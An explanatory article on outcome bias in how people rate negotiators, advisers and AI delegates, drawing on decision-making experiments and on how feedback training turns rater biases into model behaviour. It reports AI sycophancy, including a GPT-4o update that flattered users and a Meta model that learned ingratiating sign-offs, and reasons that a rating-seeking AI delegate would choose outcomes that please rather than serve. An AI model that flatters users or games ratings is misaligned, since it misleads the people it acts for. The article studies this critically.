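# Outcome bias when people rate their negotiators, advisors and AI delegates

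## What is outcome bias, and how does luck enter a negotiated result?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher when it turns out well than when it turns out badly, even though the choice and the information behind it were the same. Psychologists have looked for it in judgments of medical, financial, legal and ethical decisions. It matters wherever one person acts for another, because the client often learns little beyond the result. It has recently become relevant to AI too, because companies now build systems that bargain and buy for people, and they train the underlying models partly on human ratings.

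A principal (some studies say "client") is a person for whom someone else decides, advises or negotiates. The agent is whoever acts for the principal, such as a lawyer, an estate agent, a fund manager or a piece of software. An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or transacts for a person. Researchers have begun to test such systems. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models haggle over real consumer products, with one as buyer and one as seller. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in an office marketplace for a week without checking back with them before closing deals. In the run that was carried out for real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

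Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision maker could know when making it, so a good decision can end badly and a foolish one can end well. But a result can also be evidence of decision quality, which makes outcome bias harder to identify. If a surgeon knew things about a patient that an outsider does not, the outsider may learn something from the patient's death about how sensible the operation was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) dealt with this by giving raters all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the odds, and varying only the result. The raters could then learn nothing more about the decision from the result, so any effect it had on their ratings was outcome bias. Baron and Hershey found such an effect in all five of their experiments.

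Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment that Baron and Hershey describe, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked what odds someone who didn't know the ending would have given. They gave higher odds for the actual ending than people who really didn't know it.

A failed sale can lead a seller into hindsight bias, outcome bias or both. Suppose an agent advises her to turn down an offer and wait, and both of them know that the buyer has a 20% chance of leaving. The buyer leaves. If the seller now insists that anyone could have seen it coming and that the risk was more like 50%, she shows hindsight bias. If she still puts the risk at 20% but rates the advice as poor, when she would have praised it had the buyer stayed, she shows outcome bias. Hindsight bias can add to outcome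 bias, since an inflated estimate of the risk gives her a further reason to mark the agent down. Writing the odds down beforehand should help against hindsight bias, but it doesn't reduce outcome bias, because a seller can show outcome bias without disputing the odds.

### What a negotiator does not control

A reservation price is the least a seller would take or the most a buyer would pay. A party's surplus is how much better the agreed price is for them than their reservation price. If a seller would take as little as $5,000 for a car and gets $5,500, her surplus is $500.

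Her agent has no say over the buyer's limit and usually does not know it. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a paper on AI shopping agents, describes the most a consumer will pay as the seller's central unknown. That limit depends on the buyer's alternatives. Someone who can get a similar car down the road for $5,600 has little reason to pay more here. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which studies AI bargaining agents, builds this link into its instructions by telling each agent that it has a reservation price and can always trade with an outside market at exactly that price if the talks fail. In one version, the seller's agent knows the buyer's limit, while the buyer's agent knows only that the seller's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range. Every offer an agent makes in that buyer's position is partly a bet on where the seller's limit falls.

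Deadlines work in a similar way. A buyer who needs a car for a new job that starts on Monday may accept a price on Friday that he would have refused a month earlier. The seller's agent may notice the hurry and use it, which is skill, but it was luck that a buyer in a hurry answered the advertisement.

This leaves the principal with a problem that no amount of care in reading the price will solve. Suppose that two sellers each have a car they would let go for $5,000. One seller's agent meets a buyer whose limit is $5,600 and gets $5,500. The other's meets a buyer whose limit is $7,000 and gets $5,800. The second price is higher, yet the first agent won $500 of the $600 that was there to win, and the second only $800 of $2,000. In general:

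price = seller's limit + agent's share × (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

The seller knows the price and her own limit, but not the buyer's limit or how much of the gap between the two limits her agent captured. She cannot work out either from what she knows, because a strong negotiator facing a buyer with a low limit can get the same price as a weak negotiator facing a buyer with a high one.

Project Deal provides rough estimates of how much a price depends on each side's agent. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly assigned people either its stronger model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Using the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs, Anthropic estimated that an item fetched $2.68 more when Opus sold it and $2.45 less when Opus bought it. So a seller gained about as much from facing a weak agent as from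 having a strong one. Neither amount is trivial against a median price of $12, and she could not have told the two effects apart from the price alone. The raw averages point the same way (Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers), but they may cover different goods, so the estimates for repeated items are better evidence.

Single sales varied much more. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus had opened at $60 and Haiku at $40, but several interested buyers then bid Opus's price up, so the $65 depended partly on the agent's judgment and partly on who else wanted the ruby. A seller would ordinarily see only one of these prices. The participants saw the results of all four runs, and they still rated the two models'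 deals as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 as the even-handed midpoint.

A principal who judges a negotiator by the price is not necessarily biased, since she may lack the information to judge better. She shows outcome bias in the strict sense when she has that information and the result still sways her.

### The measured-or-firm choice

Consider again the seller with the $5,000 limit, whose agent now has two options. The agent can make a measured offer of $5,500, which any buyer of this kind will accept, for a certain surplus of $500. Or the agent can hold firm at $5,600. Four in five buyers will pay that, for a surplus of $600, but the fifth will walk away for good, leaving no surplus. The agent knows these odds but cannot tell which kind of buyer this is.

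Holding firm is worth 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $0 = $480 on average, $20 less than the measured offer. In a hundred such sales, the firm agent does $100 better in about eighty and $500 worse in about twenty, which comes to $8,000 gained and $10,000 lost. Holding firm is therefore the worse choice for a principal who cares about average surplus, even though it has an 80% chance of looking like the better one in any single sale.

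The example depends on that assumption about the principal. A risk-averse seller has even more reason to want the measured offer, while one who owes somebody $5,600 by Friday could sensibly tell her agent to hold out for it. The margin is also thin. Holding firm breaks even when the chance of success is five in six, about 83%, so an agent who honestly put the chance at 84% would be right, on that belief, to hold firm. The choice has the same structure as one of the gambles that Baron and Hershey gave their subjects, $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. In their gamble, though, the risky option was worth more on average ($240) than the certain one, and here it is worth less.

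Judging by outcomes can also encourage too much caution. If the odds change so that nine buyers in ten will pay $5,600, holding firm is worth $540 on average and is the better choice, but one seller in ten still ends up with no sale. If the sellers who end up with no sale are furious enough and the others are only mildly pleased, an agent who wants good ratings will do better by taking the safe $500 every time.

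### How feedback training works

A human agent who wants good ratings has to work out what earns them, whereas an AI model's developer trains it to produce more of what people rated highly. This is called feedback training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores how well people would like a response. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward the high-scoring ones. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes methods such as training on tasks where a program can check the answer.

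The ratings come in several forms. A rater may give a mark on a scale, or a user may press thumbs up or thumbs down. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can leave on a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, but that was enough to train a reward model that predicts how likely a given reply is to earn a heart. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses, A and B, and picks the better. Developers commonly fit the reward model so that its scores r satisfy

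probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When A and B have equal scores, people choose each half the time. If people choose A three times out of four, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. The scale has no natural unit, and only the gaps between scores matter.

A seller might give her AI delegate a thumbs down because her buyer walked away. The sale is already over, so her rating can't make it any worse. When the developer pools thousands of ratings, mistakes that run in different directions mostly cancel out, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction remains. The reward model cannot distinguish this shared mistake from a real preference, so it learns the mistake as something people like.

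Training can then enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. In their standard idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales so that the total is one again, where r is the response's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. Suppose raters lean slightly toward some habit, so that it wins 55 of 100 comparisons between otherwise equal responses. That lean would be very hard to notice in any one conversation, but in the reward model it becomes a bonus of about 0.2. If one response in ten showed the habit before training, a gentle push (β = 1) raises its share to about 12%, and a hard one (β = 10) to about 45%.

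The same mathematics limits the effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that this kind of training amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. It also has little to amplify if the untrained model almost never shows the habit. And developers usually combine several reward signals, so one can counteract another.

That check can fail. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Individual ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI believes that in aggregate they favoured agreeable answers and, together with other changes, weakened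 the main signal that had kept sycophancy down. This was the company's early assessment of an update with several changes, so it does not show how much the ratings alone contributed. At Meta, Han and colleagues compared models that differed only in the weight on the heart signal, and the one with the heaviest weight drew 28% more hearts than the one with none. They also found that when the signal was weighted too heavily, a model learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

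Neither case involved bargaining or luck. In both, people judged a reply as they read it, without waiting to see how things turned out. When an agent carries out a whole task, the rating may come later. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect that as the assistant takes on longer jobs, users will give feedback less often and judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit. For an AI delegate selling a car, that outcome would be either a sale at a particular price or no sale.

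## How far do results move ratings when the rater knows what the agent knew?

A seller who hears only that her delegate lost the buyer has to guess what the delegate knew at the time. Baron and Hershey told their raters what the decision-maker knew, and some later experimenters have done the same with real money at stake.

### Surgery, cards and roulette

Baron and Hershey first asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to judge 15 medical decisions. One was about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable),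 and were reminded to judge the thinking behind it.

Students gave the physician an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Over all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Students rated the success higher in 44% of the comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in 46%. Each student read both versions, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Repeating answers would make the gap smaller.

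Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, though all seven had rated the successes higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight also believed they had ignored the results, but each had rated the successes between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher.

Because twenty students is a small sample, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their predictions and analyses and then repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two or repeat an earlier answer. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The gap was 1.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the typical spread of ratings among people who read the same version. When the patient had chosen the operation, the ratings were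 1.76 and 0.90, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations.

Those effects look larger than the original ones (0.53 and 0.21 for the same case), but Aiyer and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the two designs differ. They also made everyone answer four comprehension questions before rating, including whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn attention to the result. The replication is strong evidence that the effect exists, but much weaker evidence of how large it would be for a lost car sale.

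People rated the physician's decision and the patient's equally after a success, but rated the physician's lower after a failure, although the decision and the odds were the same. People seem to judge a decision more harshly for bad luck when it was made for someone else. Part of the difference may come from a separate objection, that the patient should have made the choice himself. But people raised even ethical objections of this sort more often when the physician's operation had failed (29 people) than when it had succeeded (16).

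Unlike the 1988 students, most of the online raters thought that results should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the averages in the four groups ran from 4.1 to 4.5. Only 44 people said that results probably or definitely shouldn't count, and they still gave 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. (The paper's discussion at one point describes these 44 as thinking outcomes important, but its results show the opposite.) People answered the question about whether results should count after rating the decision, so some may have been defending what they had just done. Even so, most of the online raters had no rule against counting results, whereas most of the students Baron and Hershey questioned had such a rule and broke it. The online raters might not take it as a criticism to be told that the result had swayed their rating.

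A reader of a medical case may also suspect that the doctor knew more than the description includes. Baron and Hershey's third experiment therefore used gambles. They told 40 students that a fair roulette wheel decided every outcome and that the person choosing had no more relevant information than the students did. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice higher if the gamble would have paid nothing (15.1) than if it would have paid $300 (9.3).

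These students rated the safe choice above the gamble even when the gamble had won. Weighted by the odds, gambling gets an average rating of 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = 4.7, and taking the $200 gets 0.8 × 9.3 + 0.2 × 15.1 = 10.5. An adviser who wanted their approval would take the $200 and give up $40 of average winnings. The students may simply have preferred certainty, so this need not be outcome bias. Baron and Hershey did not collect ratings without a result, so we can't tell how much of the gap is an extra penalty for losing.

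Results also affect how people rate the person who made the decision. In the fourth experiment, 29 students rated physicians' decisions and then predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. To rule out the obvious reasons for blaming the physician, the instructions said that the physician never performed the procedure, had no control over who did, and had no information that the students lacked. Baron and Hershey also excluded the ratings of anyone who thought that results should count. Predicted competence was still slightly higher after good results than after bad ones, by 3.4 points, although in 62% of comparisons the student gave both physicians the same score. Students whose ratings of decisions depended more on the results also tended to make predictions that depended more on them (the correlation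 was 0.85).

The last experiment was the most similar to delegation. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a course on thinking and decision-making to imagine that a classmate would twice choose a deck of cards for both of them. Each of them would get $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate always tried one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. The students then said whether they would let this person choose again, at various prices.

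Some students read that the classmate had begun with the mystery deck and then switched. Switching was right after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck was poor, but a mistake after a red card, which made it look more promising. The classmate who lost had therefore made the better choices. Yet of the 29 students who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group did not change their minds.

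### Investing someone else's money

None of those raters had real money at stake, but the principals in a laboratory experiment in Tilburg did. Economists paired 67 student principals with 67 student agents. The agent divided 100 points of the principal's money between a safe asset, which kept its value, and a risky one, which returned three and a half times the stake one time in three and nothing otherwise. On average, the risky asset returned about 17% more than the stake. The principal saw exactly how much the agent had put into it and could then pay the agent up to 100 points from a separate sum. Each pair played five rounds, so the principal had a reason to pay for the level of risk she wanted, regardless of the outcome.

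Half the principals had to pay before they learned the result. They gave 18.7 points on average when the investment was about to succeed and 18.9 when it was about to fail. The others paid afterwards, and gave 28.8 points on average after a success and 10.5 after a failure. A point was worth only a cent, but lucky agents earned nearly three times as much as unlucky ones. After adjusting for how much the agent had invested, the difference between success and failure was 16.6 points.

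The same economists then asked 297 people online about an imaginary adviser who had $10,000 of their money. Those who knew the result rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the outcome separately, so they could be pleased with the outcome but dissatisfied with the decision. The table gives average satisfaction with the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Amount put into the risky asset | Result unknown | Success | Failure |
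|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| $8,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Success raised ratings of a decision that people otherwise disliked, while failure had a smaller effect. Ratings of the bold investment started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, but ratings of the cautious one had plenty of room and did not fall at all. This pattern rewards advisers for taking risks only when the risks succeed, and this one failed two times in three. Weighted by those odds, the bold adviser's rating averages about 2.8 and the cautious one's about 4.9, even though the bold investment is worth more on average.

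People may work out what they wanted only after seeing what they got, so a third experiment, in Heidelberg, had 162 principals state their wishes first, using one of five labels from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth". Their agents then decided how much of €10 to risk. Each principal saw her own request, the amount invested and the result, and sent the agent one of four messages about the decision, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. With zero as neutral, agents who had followed the request but been unlucky averaged 0.6, while those who had departed from it but been lucky averaged 1.1.

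So a lucky agent who ignored the request pleased principals more than an unlucky one who followed it. Principals had some excuse, because the labels were loose. The economists counted an agent as obedient if the amount fell within the range the principal had earlier attached to the label, and a principal might well forgive an agent who read "balanced" differently. Principals seemed to care about obedience mainly when the investment failed. They were then happier with agents who had done as asked (0.6, against −0.2 for the others), but when the investment succeeded, obedience made no significant difference.

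### Paying to punish bad luck

How much it is wise to invest depends on one's taste for risk. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) uses a setting where the agent's contribution is easier to judge. A principal wins $6 if a die lands on one of her numbers. She starts with one number, and her agent, who has $13, can buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She sees how many he bought and can then reduce his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar. His effort consists only of these purchases, which she has already seen, so she learns nothing more about it from whether she wins.

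When principals saw both the purchases and the roll, each number the agent had bought reduced his punishment by 36 cents on average. A winning roll reduced it by 67 cents, nearly as much as two extra purchases. Other principals had to decide before they saw the roll, and for them each purchase reduced the punishment by 57 cents. This suggests that people give less weight to effort when they know the result, which would be another harm of outcome bias. But the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08, and 0.13 on a stricter test).

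Brownback and Kuhn also let some principals choose whether to see the roll before punishing. Seeing it could not help a principal who wanted to punish low effort, and such a principal would have done better not to look. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% still looked when it cost 25 cents. In another version, the agents decided whether the principal would see the roll before punishing. The agents seem to have understood the principals' bias better than the principals did. They revealed 85% of the wins but only 46% of the losses, and revealing a win did reduce their punishment.

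Brownback and Kuhn cite a 2009 report by Gino, Moore and Bazerman that people consider both intentions and results when judging whether an act was moral. The law often does the same. Brownback and Kuhn note that Oregon's minimum sentence is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder. It is less clear that counting results is a mistake here, because someone may think that a completed crime deserves more punishment without thinking that the criminal chose any worse. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments, by contrast, were rating the quality of the thinking. Brownback and Kuhn also mention a 2003 experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith in which only intentions mattered.

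### Why do results still matter?

In everyday speech a "bad decision" is often just one that ended badly, so some raters may misunderstand the question. This may inflate some of the numbers, but it can't account for the whole pattern. Most of the students in the 1988 experiments said that results shouldn't count, which suggests that they understood what they were rating. The online investors could express their feelings about the money in a separate question, yet the results still affected their ratings of the decision. The experiments on pay and punishment don't depend on the word "decision".

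Another possible explanation is that people share good fortune. A principal who has just won may feel generous, and one who has lost may resent an agent who is now better off than she is. This could well explain some of the pay in Tilburg, where agents who succeeded earned more if they had invested more. It explains pay after failures less well, because principals who had lost a lot through their agents paid them about as much as principals who had lost a little, despite being poorer.

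Brownback and Kuhn tested the idea more directly by letting 99 outsiders, recruited online, decide the punishment. The outsiders gained nothing from a win and had less money than either player whatever the roll, but they punished unlucky agents 28 cents more than lucky ones on average. Each purchase reduced their punishment by 20 cents, so a winning roll reduced it by about as much as 1.4 purchases. Neither sharing nor disappointment at losing one's own money can explain that. The medical cases support the same conclusion, since those raters had nothing to share either.

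Raters might also treat a result as evidence of hidden skill, although the experiments give them no sound basis for doing so. Baron and Hershey concede that people may not believe the instructions about what the decision maker knew. Some of their participants also treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

Brownback and Kuhn measured such beliefs. They showed 100 people an agent's purchases and the roll from a single round, and paid them for correctly guessing how many numbers that agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. Once people knew the purchases, the roll told them nothing more about the agent. Yet a winning roll raised the average guess by 0.16 numbers, compared with 0.46 for each number the agent had bought, so people were treating luck as evidence of what the agent was like.

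Brownback and Kuhn consider this strong evidence that mistaken beliefs drive the bias. Such beliefs probably contribute, but their effect looks too small to explain all of it. A winning roll affected the guesses about a third as much as a purchase did, but it affected the outsiders' punishments 1.4 times as much as a purchase. If the outsiders had been punishing agents only for what they believed was the agents' usual effort, the two figures should have been similar. The comparison is rough because different people did the two tasks, but a fourfold difference seems too large for that to explain.

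Another explanation is regret, in which people judge a choice by comparing its result with what the alternative would have brought. The ratings of the safe $200 show that such comparisons matter, since only the missed result varied. But regret can't be the whole explanation. The wheel decides whether the gamble pays $300 or nothing, so it changes the difference between what the man got and what he missed by $300, whichever option he picks. A rater who cared only about that difference should therefore have changed her rating by the same amount in both cases. Instead, the students' ratings moved by 14 points when he had gambled and by about 6 when he had not.

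In a negotiation, sellers would also have uneven information about what they missed. A seller whose agent held firm and lost the buyer may know that she could have had $5,500, but one whose agent settled for $5,500 will rarely find out that the buyer would have paid $5,600. If regret matters there as it did with the gambles, it is more likely to hurt the firm agent's rating than the cautious agent's.

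Results may affect ratings partly by drawing attention to one side of the argument. A death on the operating table, for example, may make the 8% risk seem more important than it did before. In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 41 students how important they found the various arguments for and against each choice. When a physician had chosen surgery, a good result made the arguments for it seem more important. They found no such shift when the patient had chosen or when the case concerned a diagnostic test, yet results still affected the ratings of those decisions. Aiyer and colleagues found that success made people somewhat more inclined to think that most others would have chosen the operation too. In an unplanned analysis, this accounted for about 15% of the effect.

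The remaining explanation is that people apply a rule of thumb too widely. A principal usually knows less than her agent, so a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey suggest that people keep using this rule even when they already know everything relevant. Brownback and Kuhn describe a similar idea from Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, that people respond as if effort were hidden, as it is in more familiar situations. This would explain why outsiders show the bias as well as principals, and why people show it even when they say results shouldn't count.

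This is the most plausible of these explanations, but mostly because the others fall short. The natural way to test it would be to vary how reliable a guide results had been in the raters' past, and none of these experiments did that. The rule alone also doesn't explain why success raised ratings of the cautious investment by more than a point while failure didn't lower them.

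## When is it reasonable to judge an agent by results?

If a seller knows only the price of a sale, she can judge her agent only by that price. Even a seller who could find out more may have good reason to go by the result. The result is evidence of skill she can't see, and it takes almost no effort to check. Being judged by it also gives the agent a reason to work when nobody is watching. How far these reasons hold depends on what she already knows about the agent's decision.

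### Hidden skill

Suppose a skilled negotiator gets a good deal 60% of the time and an unskilled one 40% of the time, and a seller thinks her agent is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 such agents, 50 are skilled, and 30 of them get a good deal on their first sale. The other 50 are unskilled, and 20 of them get one. So 30 of the 50 agents who get a good deal are skilled, and a single good deal raises the probability that her agent is skilled from 50% to 60%.

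For a longer record it is easier to work with odds, which start at 1 to 1. Each good deal multiplies the odds of skill by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each poor deal multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. After seven good deals and three poor ones:

odds of skill = 1.5⁷ × (2/3)³ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06

probability of skill = 5.06 / (1 + 5.06) ≈ 84%

A good deal and a poor one cancel out as evidence of an agent's skill, so seven good deals out of ten are exactly as strong evidence as four out of four. To be 95% sure that the agent is skilled, the seller would need to see eight more good deals than poor ones. A skilled agent adds only one to that difference in every five sales on average, so this would typically take about 40 sales. An agency might build up such a record, but somebody selling one car can't. Clients may also weigh the evidence badly, and in at least one experiment they failed to draw the correct inference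 from results.

Comparing agents by their results also assumes that skilled and unskilled agents get similar work. In *Blaming the Strawless Brickmaker*, Li and Hsee argue that a chief executive who judges the personnel department by the quality of its recruits should also consider the constraints it worked under. Similarly, if an agency gives its best negotiators the rustiest cars to sell, their prices may look worse than everyone else's.

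When the seller already knows the decision and the odds, the result gives her no further information about the agent's skill. The agent who held firm at $5,600 had an 80% chance of keeping the buyer, but a certain $5,500 was worth more on average. His choice may be evidence about his skill. If skilled agents make this mistake one time in ten and unskilled agents make it half the time, it lowers the probability that he is skilled from 50% to about 17%. But the seller learns nothing more from whether the buyer stays, because the chance of that is 80% whether or not the agent is skilled.

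### Who knows what

More generally, Baron and Hershey say that a result can properly affect a rating when it is a clue to something only the decision maker knew. They think results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. It is harder for an agent to fake a buyer than to make up good reasons for what he did.

Results can also help people estimate the odds better next time. If the seller's agent says that a buyer has an 80% chance of staying, he may be wrong. Suppose the seller thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 80% or 60%. A buyer is twice as likely to leave if the figure is 60%, so when one leaves, the probability that 60% is correct rises from 50% to 67%. She now has some reason to trust the agent's estimates less. But if 80% was the best estimate anyone could have made at the time, she has no reason to call his choice bad. In Baron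 and Hershey's third experiment, everybody knew the roulette wheel's odds, so there was no estimate to correct.

Hershey and Baron returned to the subject in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), whose subtitle asks when such judgment is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, they argued that research on the habit had failed to establish that it was a bias. He objects that they relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that if A leads to B, and B has happened, then A must have happened too. But the probabilistic version can be sound. If bad decisions end badly more often than good ones do, a bad outcome makes a bad decision more likely, though it would be a fallacy to treat it as proof. The skill calculation above is an inference of this type. Lipshitz seems on firmer ground when he argues that researchers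 can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether it is a bias.

Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, define using a result as a bias to the degree that the result gets too much weight relative to other information about how good the decision was at the time. Their own study shows how hard this definition is to apply outside a laboratory. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone and how good the 2005 decision to hold them in London had been. People who thought better of the Games also thought better of the decision (correlations of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). But most of them presumably knew little about what the Olympic committee had considered, so a successful Games was some evidence of a sensible choice. We can't tell from the correlations whether people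 gave too much weight to how the Games went.

### Hidden effort

An agent's effort can be as hard to see as his skill. Suppose that looking up recent local prices and chasing other buyers would take $30 worth of his time and raise his chance of a good deal from 40% to 60%. If he gets a flat fee, his only reason to do this is his conscience. A bonus for a good deal gives him a financial reason too if it exceeds $150, because raising his chance of getting it by 20 percentage points is then worth more than $30.

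If the seller offers such a bonus, she can be fairly confident that the agent will do the work. The deal will still be poor two times in five, and she must then withhold the bonus from an agent who, as far as she can tell, did nothing wrong. If agents knew that she would pay regardless, the bonus would give them no reason to work. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, call withholding the bonus in such cases "unjustified blame" and point out that it is part of the best contract available when effort is hidden. It is reasonable as a rule that agents know in advance, even though it judges this particular agent unfairly.

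Under the informativeness principle, which goes back to a 1979 paper by the economist Bengt Holmström, an agent's pay should depend on any signal that adds information about the agent's action beyond what other signals provide, and should not depend on pure noise. If the agent is selling a car, pay should depend on the price, because effort makes a good price more likely. A bonus that depended on a coin toss would give the agent no reason to work, and an agent who disliked risk would want a higher fee to accept it. Something outside the agent's control can still be a useful signal if it helps in interpreting the price. For instance, if used cars lost value everywhere that week, a low price is weaker evidence of laziness.

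Once the seller can see how much work the agent did, she can pay for the work itself. Brownback and Kuhn cite Holmström's finding that paying by results in that situation shares risk badly and weakens the incentive to work hard. Their dice experiment offers some support. Among agents who had bought fewer than the maximum of four extra numbers, and so could have done more, each dollar of punishment raised purchases in the next round by 0.12 numbers. Among those who had bought all four, each dollar lowered purchases by 0.19.

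### The cost of looking

A seller can read the sale price in a second, but to judge the agent's decision she has to go through the negotiation, work out what he could have known and estimate the odds. If that takes an hour and would rarely change her mind about hiring him again, she is right to judge him by the price.

This argument fails when a wrong verdict would do enough harm to justify the effort of a proper review. Baron and Hershey think judging by results is usually fairly harmless even where it doesn't apply, except in cases such as malpractice suits and elections, where a great deal depends on the verdict. The argument also fails when the rater already knows how the agent decided, because judging by results then saves her no effort.

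A quick look at the process is not necessarily better than a look at the result. *The input bias* (2003) describes how irrelevant inputs, such as hours spent in the office, distort people's judgments of quality. A seller who skims a long exchange of offers might take its length as a sign that her agent did well, even if a better negotiator would have finished in three messages.

### Blame for the roll of a die

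Gurdal and colleagues built an experiment in which none of these reasons for judging by results applied. They recruited 304 economics students and made half principals and half agents. In each of ten rounds, a principal met a new agent, who chose for her between a lottery and a safe payment, such as a 25% chance of $20 or a certain $4. She knew the odds and saw his choice. A four-sided die, thrown in front of everyone, then settled the lottery whether or not he had chosen it. Finally, she divided as much as $15 of the experimenters' money, none of which she could keep, between him and another agent picked at random.

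The table gives the average pay that Gurdal and colleagues' simplest estimate implies for the principal's own agent.

| Agent's choice | Lottery won | Lottery lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | $12.24 | $4.22 |
| Safe payment | $8.32 | $10.17 |

The bottom row is more surprising because the die made no difference to the principal's money when the agent had taken the safe payment, yet she paid him less if the lottery would have won. Whichever option he chose, he earned less when the other would have turned out better. After adjusting for the size of the payoffs and the quality of the choice, the gap was $4.42 for agents who had chosen the lottery and $1.67 for those who had played safe. Principals also rewarded good choices, paying about 49 cents more for each dollar of expected value the choice added. So for an agent who had played safe, a lucky roll raised his pay about as much as a choice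 with $3.40 more expected value would have.

When a safe choice turned out to be the wrong one, principals gave the other agent $1.83 more, almost exactly the amount they took from their own agent, so they weren't simply in a bad mood with everyone. In two further versions, with 250 new students, principals who wanted to pay their agents had to use their own money. The gap after a safe choice was smaller in these versions, but still between $0.79 and $1.07.

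Gurdal and colleagues think that people respond as they would in a more familiar situation, where a principal can't see how carefully her agent researched the options before choosing. If careful research would often reveal whether a lottery would win, she should pay him only when his choice turns out better. She should pay less even for a safe choice if the lottery would have won, because a diligent agent would probably have discovered that.

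The theory also predicts how large the two rewards should be relative to each other. An agent who does no research could always pick the lottery or always play safe, and the principal doesn't want either shortcut to pay better than the other. She therefore sets the rewards so that

chance of winning × reward for choosing a winning lottery = chance of losing × reward for avoiding a losing one

For a lottery with a 25% chance of winning, the reward for picking a winner should be three times the reward for avoiding a loser. With a 75% chance, it should be a third of the reward for avoiding a loser.

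This explains the broad pattern well, including the bottom row of the table, which disappointment about money can't explain. The details fit less well. In the main experiment the ratio between the two rewards did fall as the lottery's chance of winning rose, but it ranged only from roughly 0.8 to 1.8. When principals paid with their own money, the relationship vanished in one version and was uncertain in the other. Baron and Hershey's gamble with an 80% chance of $300 fits worse still. At those odds, the wheel should have mattered four times as much to ratings of the safe choice as to ratings of the gamble, and it mattered less than half as much. (Those students were rating the quality of someone's thinking, which may not follow the same rule as pay.)

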